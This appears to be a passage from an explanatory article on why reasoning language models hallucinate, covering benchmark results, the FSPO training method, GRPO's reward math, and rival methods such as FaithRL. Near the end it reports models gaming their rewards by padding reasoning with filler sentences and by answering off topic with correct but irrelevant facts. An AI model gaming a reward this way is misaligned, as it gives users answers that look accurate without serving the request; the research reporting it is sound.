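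Scores for newer models are harder to compare with those from 2023. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 81.5% of HaluEval's questions correctly, but it had the source passage, while ChatGPT scored 62.59% without it. *aiXamine* (2026) ranks GPT-5 first on hallucination overall, followed by Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, but this ranking combines several tests.

Newer models have still made many errors on harder material. *HalluHard* (2026) measures hallucinations over several turns of conversation about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, had an average hallucination rate of 60.0%, while a version that apparently could search the web had a rate of 30.2%. The second version had a lower rate on medical guidelines (29.2% against 85.6%), in line with Li's earlier results for retrieval, but a slightly higher rate on code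 (29.0% against 25.7%).

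## Why reasoning models hallucinate, and how to train against it

Most of the models in Li's benchmark papers answered directly, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps toward its answer. Reasoning models have become much better at mathematics and programming since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that the training behind this progress also makes models hallucinate more, and they propose a remedy called FSPO. They first posted the paper in May 2025 as *The Hallucination Dilemma* and presented it at the NeurIPS conference under the new title.

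### Rewarding right answers

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the score can be 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to grade the steps.

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage A, which compares its reward R with the rest of the group:

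A = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer when the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. Since all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, a false sentence in the reasoning becomes more likely when the final answer is right.

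### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng compared six ordinary models with six related reasoning models on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. They also used HaluEval's question-answering samples, asking each model to choose between the correct answer and the false one. The reasoning models did worse. For example, DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 51.8% of the time on HaluEval, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company.

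The table gives some of the scores from the paper's main results, which also include two OpenAI models. Higher is better.

| Model | Type | TruthfulQA (%) | HaluEval questions (%) | HalluQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 23.2 | 29.6 | 23.7 |
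| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, distilled | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than the paper's title implies. Four of the six reasoning models are distilled, meaning that DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate R1's written reasoning. They did not go through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so their errors are not evidence of what it does to a model. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, beat GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, which is evidence in the other direction, although OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models are related.

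Some of the scores are also too low to reflect factual errors alone. Guessing would give about 50% on HaluEval, yet the smallest distilled model got 11.6%. It may have strongly preferred the false answers, but more likely it often gave no usable answer, as Alpaca probably did in the 2023 tests. Li and Ng found some failures of this kind when they read 200 HaluEval responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. The most common cause of error was a mistake in the reasoning, and the second was a final answer that didn't match correct reasoning. Some responses also reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and changed to a wrong one.

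In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta found a similar gap in longer answers. They split each answer into separate claims and checked them against Google results. Averaged over six sets of questions, the evidence supported 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's. It supported 38.3% of QwQ-32B's claims and 51.4% of those from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. QwQ gave more supported facts per answer than the ordinary Qwen model, but R1 gave fewer than V3.

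Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* when they grouped models by how they were trained. Four models had the full training sequence, examples of long reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, and all four answered more factual questions correctly than their ordinary counterparts. R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 23.8% for V3. On the easier TriviaQA, R1 scored 79.0% and V3 scored 76.8%.

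Models that had only part of this training mostly did worse. MiMo-7B fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning without the initial examples, and all five distilled models lost accuracy on average across the two tests. Yao and colleagues found that models with partial training often repeated the same flawed idea in different words or gave a final answer that did not follow from their reasoning. Li and Ng also saw the second fault in R1.

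The findings on distilled models agree, and the dispute is mainly about models with the full training. Part of the dispute comes from the choice of measure. Yao and colleagues counted correct answers, and a model that declines fewer questions can give both more correct answers and more false ones. R1 may therefore be better than V3 at recalling a single fact and still make more errors in an answer with dozens of claims. The comparisons were also imperfect because Yao and colleagues could not run the base version of V3 from which DeepSeek built R1, so they used the finished V3, which has had other training.

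In their survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Mohan Li and colleagues (2026) found no comparison in 58 sources where one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability while everything else stayed the same. They caution that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning training is harmless. On present evidence, many reasoning models hallucinate more than similar ordinary models on some tasks, but nobody has established that reinforcement learning is the reason.

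### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng also give a mathematical account of how a right-or-wrong reward could lead to hallucination. They first argue that the training signal is noisy when right answers are rare. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the reward has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, also depends on p(1 − p).

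That variance is small when the chance of success, p, is low, falling from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01. The argument works only if we measure the noise relative to the signal, which shrinks even faster. Dividing the variance by the square of the average gives (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 99 at p = 0.01. A model with a 1% chance of success will produce no right answer in about 92% of groups of eight answers.

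The next argument concerns entropy, the spread of a model's predictions. A model has to try different answers to find a rare correct one, and if it keeps doing so, it will sometimes write false ones. But the analysis assumes a constraint that forces the model to keep exploring, which is why the randomness persists. Developers do not always impose this constraint, and without it, reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied.

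Finally, a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If it is so confident that it gives the same false answer every time, every attempt gets a reward of 0, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. The model stays at what the paper calls a spurious local optimum, even though a better answer exists.

These arguments explain more convincingly why training fails to remove errors than why it adds them, since a model that gets stuck is no worse than it was before. The arguments also apply most directly to the training questions, which are often mathematical, while the benchmarks test factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues at Meta suggest a simpler explanation, that developers reward models for mathematics and code and neglect factual accuracy, but they did not test it separately.

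### Checking steps while the model answers

Before FSPO, Li worked on two systems that check a model's steps while it is answering. *Think&Cite*, Li's first paper with Ng, describes a system that builds an answer sentence by sentence, retrieves passages to cite, and explores possible continuations as branches of a tree. It scores each branch on the quality of the text so far and on whether the cited passages support that text. The model's comments on its own partial answers also help guide the search.

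*Think More, Hallucinate Less*, a January 2025 paper led by Xiaoxue Cheng, also uses a tree search, with a trained evaluator that scores each step for hallucination. Searching for every sentence takes a lot of compute, so the system answers easy questions or steps directly and uses the slow search only for difficult ones. The paper is compatible with the NeurIPS paper, despite their seemingly contradictory titles, because the evaluator checks the extra thinking as it happens, whereas a right-or-wrong reward checks only the final answer.

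### How FSPO works

FSPO, short for Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization, moves the checking into training, so that the finished model needs no search. Each factual training question comes with passages from Wikipedia. A separate program, HHEM-2.1, compares every sentence z of the model's reasoning with those passages, and the sentence gets a score r(z):

- r(z) = +1 if the evidence supports the sentence
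- r(z) = 0 if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it
- r(z) = −1 if the evidence contradicts it

The total reward for a response with N sentences is

R = R(answer) + (1/N) × Σ r(z).

Suppose the model gives the right answer after four sentences of reasoning, two of them supported, one neutral and one contradicted. The sentence scores average (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.25, so the response earns 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

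FSPO turns these rewards into advantages as GRPO does, then changes the sign of the advantage for some sentences:

- If A > 0 and r(z) = −1, the tokens in the sentence get −A.
- If A < 0 and r(z) = +1, they also get −A.
- In all other cases they keep A.

If the response in the example has an advantage of +1, training makes the supported and neutral sentences more likely and the contradicted one less likely. If a response has an advantage of −1, training still makes any supported sentence in it more likely, even if the final answer is wrong.

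This also helps with the stuck model. Eight wrong answers would all earn 0 under the ordinary reward, but their sentence scores will usually differ, so the model can still learn from them. However, a wrong answer with good reasoning can earn more than a right answer with bad reasoning. If a wrong answer earns 0, one with fully supported reasoning gets a total of 1, while a right answer whose sentence scores average −0.5 gets only 0.5.

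### Results

Li and Ng trained three small models on about 2,000 factual questions with evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems had no evidence passages, so the reward for them depended only on the final answer. A training run took about a day on four high-end processors. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions, improved the most.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After FSPO (%) |
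|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 48.0 | 83.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 | 58.4 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 | 52.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 35.7 | 75.5 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 65.2 | 89.5 |

The HaluEval score is higher than o1's 70.2%, but it probably overstates the gain in factual accuracy. The model started at about the level of guessing, so some of the gain may come from learning to give its choice in the required format. The test also resembles the training material, because many of the factual training questions came from HotpotQA, a collection of Wikipedia questions that HaluEval also used. This objection applies less to TruthfulQA and HalluQA, where the gains were smaller but still large.

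Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions might also have improved the model, so Li and Ng trained two other versions to measure the effect of the sentence scores. One used GRPO with the answer reward alone, and the other added the sentence scores to the reward without changing any signs. FSPO did better than both on MATH-500 and HaluEval, which suggests that the sign change matters. Li and Ng ran this comparison with only one of the three models.

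HaluEval accuracy improved with up to 2,000 factual training questions but was mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000, and mathematics scores fell at 8,000. The researchers did not test models larger than 8 billion parameters because of the cost. They also warned that someone could misuse the method to train persuasive, "selectively factual" systems, for example to spread propaganda.

FSPO needs no evidence after training, but during training it can score only sentences that the supplied passages cover. A true statement that the passages don't contain gets no reward, and the checking program's mistakes carry over into the reward. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) makes the related criticism that FSPO and similar methods rely largely on outside knowledge and reveal little about how errors arise during reasoning.

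### Criticism and another reward

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) object that FSPO averages its sentence scores into one coarse grade and so doesn't penalize the particular steps that are false. This is true of the total reward but leaves out the sign change, which penalizes a contradicted sentence in an otherwise good response. The objection is still partly right, because the size of the penalty depends on how the whole response compares with its group, so a false sentence in a response of about average quality gets almost no penalty.

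Averages are also easy to inflate. If the response in the earlier example gained four more supported sentences that added nothing to the argument, its reward would rise from 1.25 to about 1.63. When Nie and colleagues rewarded individual steps, they saw models pad their reasoning in this way and added a penalty for repetition. Li and Ng found that FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's, so padding was probably not a serious problem in their experiments.

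The rival method, FaithRL, cuts a response off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, so training can compare the bad step directly with a replacement. Nie and colleagues tested it alongside FSPO and GRPO on three small reasoning models that answered questions about a supplied text. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answers the text supported, and the second is a score for overlap with the correct answer.

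| Model | Before training | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FSPO barely changed the two Qwen3 models, a much weaker result than Li and Ng reported on their own tests. But the GRPO results partly support their concern about rewarding only the answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO left the overlap score almost unchanged, while the share of supported answers fell by more than eight points. The distilled model's final answers became better supported during GRPO training, but its reasoning became less well supported.

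FSPO and FaithRL both need a question with a known answer and a text to check against. The Meta team wanted to train models on open requests, such as a request for a biography, where no single answer is correct. Chen and colleagues used this reward:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web search supports. B is 1 if another model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. The reward applies only to the final answer, so it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true. Searching the live web for every answer also takes a lot of computing, although the team cut the time per check from about two minutes to under five seconds.

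They trained Llama 3.1 8B with μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, so the main version had no separate reward for detail. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0. A GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons.

Without the quality term, the model learned to earn rewards by going off topic. In an early experiment, it answered a question about Leon Wildes by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only accuracy and detail, 74.5% of claims were supported, more than in the main version, but the judge preferred those answers only 36.9% of the time.
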